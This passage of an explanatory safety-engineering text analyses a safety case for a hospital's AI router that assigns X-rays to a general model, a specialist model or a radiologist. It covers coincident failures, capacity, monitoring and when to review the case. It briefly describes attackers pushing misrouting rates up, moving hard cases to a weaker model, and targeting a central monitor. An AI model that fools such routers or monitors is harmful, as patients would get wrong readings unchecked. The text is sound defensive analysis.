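Here the smallest of the three chances is 0.02, and even that is an upper bound only if the router's misrouting rate stays at 2% under attack. If the hospital measured the rate on ordinary traffic, an attacker could push it much higher.

According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers have historically written safety cases and security cases separately. A router needs both kinds of reasoning, because an attacker looks for ways to combine faults that would otherwise coincide only by chance.

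Failures can also coincide without an attacker, simply because some cases are hard for every part of the system. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this, originally about software and the tools that check it. Applied to a router and an agent, with $b(x)$ as the chance that the router misroutes case $x$ and $t(x)$ as the chance that the agent then fails on it, the chance of both is

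$$\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur is the product of their average probabilities. The covariance between those probabilities is positive when both tend to be high on the same cases.

Suppose 10% of X-rays are hard. The router misroutes 11% of those and 1% of the others, which averages 2%. The general model misreads 75% of the hard ones and 25% of the others, which averages 30%. Independence would predict that 0.6% of cases are both misrouted and misread. The true figure is

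$$0.1\times0.11\times0.75+0.9\times0.01\times0.25=0.0105$$

or about 1.05%. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual figure to the predicted one the *coincident-failure ratio*. Here it is 1.75, where 1 would mean independence. The hospital can estimate it by comparing the general model's error rate on misrouted test cases, 52.5% in this example, with its rate on all cases, 30%. An estimate from ordinary cases still understates what a deliberate attacker could do.

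Buying the agents from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem points out that two companies may license the same model or train on the same public data. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, even 27 programs written separately by people failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

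When a system has many layers of protection, its safety can depend greatly on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single protection.

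The safest response is to have at least one protection that can meet the limit by itself. Suppose the hospital's software lets at most five reports in 10,000 go out without review, regardless of what any model outputs. The rate of harm from unreviewed reports then can't exceed 0.0005, however an attacker combines the other failures. The hospital would still have to consider harm that reviewers miss.

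Doubts about the premises themselves add up differently. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the six, it may be only 70% sure that all of them are true, since each could be false in different circumstances. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that some doubt usually remains even when much of a case has strong support. The risk owner should therefore see the doubts about each premise as well as the overall estimate.

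### When strengthening one premise weakens another

Sending more cases to the safest agent can weaken the safety case if it exceeds that agent's capacity. Suppose the radiologist can read 100 X-rays a day at normal accuracy and the router sends 80. A more cautious threshold sends 130. After five days, 150 X-rays are waiting, which is a day and a half's work. If the radiologist instead hurries through all 130 each day, accuracy may fall, as in the fatigue curves that Zhang and colleagues used to build FALCON. The extra caution strengthens the safeguards premise at first, but then breaks the capacity premise and may eventually weaken both.

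Training a router to resist attacks strengthens the routing premise but can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases, as with SARD. The safety case therefore has to include how often the hospital expects attacks and which patients they might target.

Strict checks on agent cards turn away honest agents. At the false-alarm rates in *We Have All the Cards*, the hospital would lose about one of 20 honest vendors if it used the best judge, and nine if it used another. With fewer vendors, it would have less spare capacity, and the remaining agents would be more likely to share a model and its blind spots.

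Monitoring makes several other premises of the safety case harder to satisfy. Rechecking readings takes radiologists' time, and Yang and colleagues warn that broader monitoring can concentrate sensitive information and control in one place. A monitor that can read every patient's note and stop every report would be a valuable target for an attacker.

Because of these conflicts, the evidence for all six premises has to come from the same configuration. A hospital could truthfully report good accuracy under attack at a cautious threshold and short queues at a relaxed one, even though no single threshold gives both. The test of the complete system should use the same thresholds, staffing levels, permissions and card checks as the hospital will.

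### The alternative of one strong model

Engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce it, so a safety case for a router should include the reason the hospital needs a router. If the hospital used the specialist model for every X-ray, the safety case would no longer need the premise about routing or most of the premise about descriptions. The hospital would still need safeguards, capacity, limits on authority and monitoring, but it would have only one model to test.

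Sending every X-ray to the specialist model would also lose the benefits of having several agents. The model's weaknesses would affect every patient, an outage would stop the whole service, and no case would reach the radiologist. If the hospital kept the radiologist for difficult X-rays, it would still need a way to choose which ones.

A simple example shows how close the comparison can be. Suppose the two arrangements perform as follows on 1,000 ordinary cases:

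| Arrangement | Cases | Error rate | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router: general model | 800 easy | 2% | 16 |
| Router: specialist model | 150 hard | 6% | 9 |
| Router: radiologist | 50 hardest | 4% | 2 |
| Specialist model alone | All 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

The routed system makes 27 errors, three fewer than the specialist alone, and costs 19 units instead of 30 at the fees used earlier. If an attacker can move hard cases from the specialist to the general model, which misreads 60% of them, each case moved adds 0.54 errors on average. Moving six of the 1,000 cases is enough to make the router less accurate on average than the specialist alone. The router is still cheaper, so the risk owner has to decide whether the saving justifies the extra risk.

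A fair test would give the attacker the same abilities against both arrangements, because altered images can fool the specialist model directly. Researchers rarely make such comparisons. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of multi-agent systems in which the attack also made sense against a single agent, and only six included that comparison. In Bhatti and Vaddina's tests, routers designed for safety barely did better than the best single model.

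The hospital might prefer to claim that its router is no worse than the specialist model alone. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often rely on such comparisons when they lack an agreed standard of correct behavior, even though the older system may never have been certified. A router that is no worse than an unsafe model can still be unsafe, so the hospital still needs its limit of one case in 1,000.

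Between the two extremes, the hospital could use a fixed rule that sends emergency X-rays to the radiologist and routine ones to the specialist model. This gives up most of the savings, but it leaves no trained router for an attacker to fool. This setup is a harder baseline for the full router to beat than the specialist model alone.

### When to reopen the case

A safety case applies only to the system and conditions it describes. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. The hospital should decide in advance which changes will reopen its case:

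| Change | Premises to recheck |
|---|---|
| A new agent joins | All six, since it affects the router's choices and the load on the other agents |
| A vendor changes a model | Routing, safeguards and descriptions |
| Traffic shifts, as in a flu season | Routing, capacity and monitoring |
| A radiologist leaves or shifts change | Capacity and monitoring |
| The hospital changes a threshold, fee or permission | Routing, capacity and authority |
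| Researchers publish a new attack | Routing first, then any premise the attack affects |
| A serious error or near miss occurs | All six, until the hospital knows the cause |

The hospital can't rely on vendors to announce every change. Lee and colleagues list model updates outside the operator's control among the reasons an AI system can't be approved once and then left alone. The hospital could run the same 200 old X-rays through each model every night. If the answers suddenly differ more than usual, the model has probably changed, even if its overall accuracy looks the same.

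Live measurements can provide other warnings. Lee and colleagues describe *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims to current data from the system. For example, the hospital could review the capacity premise if the specialist model's share exceeds 25% for a day, or if the radiologist's daily load exceeds 100 cases. Reid and colleagues warn that tests can also go out of date because of what others do. In their example, a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later.

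The hospital also needs a safe way to operate while it reviews the safety case. If the general model has changed, the hospital could stop it from releasing reports and have people review its drafts until new tests are complete. Suspending the model would move up to 800 cases a day to the other two agents. If they can't handle that many, the hospital should postpone routine X-rays to avoid the overload that the capacity premise is supposed to rule out.
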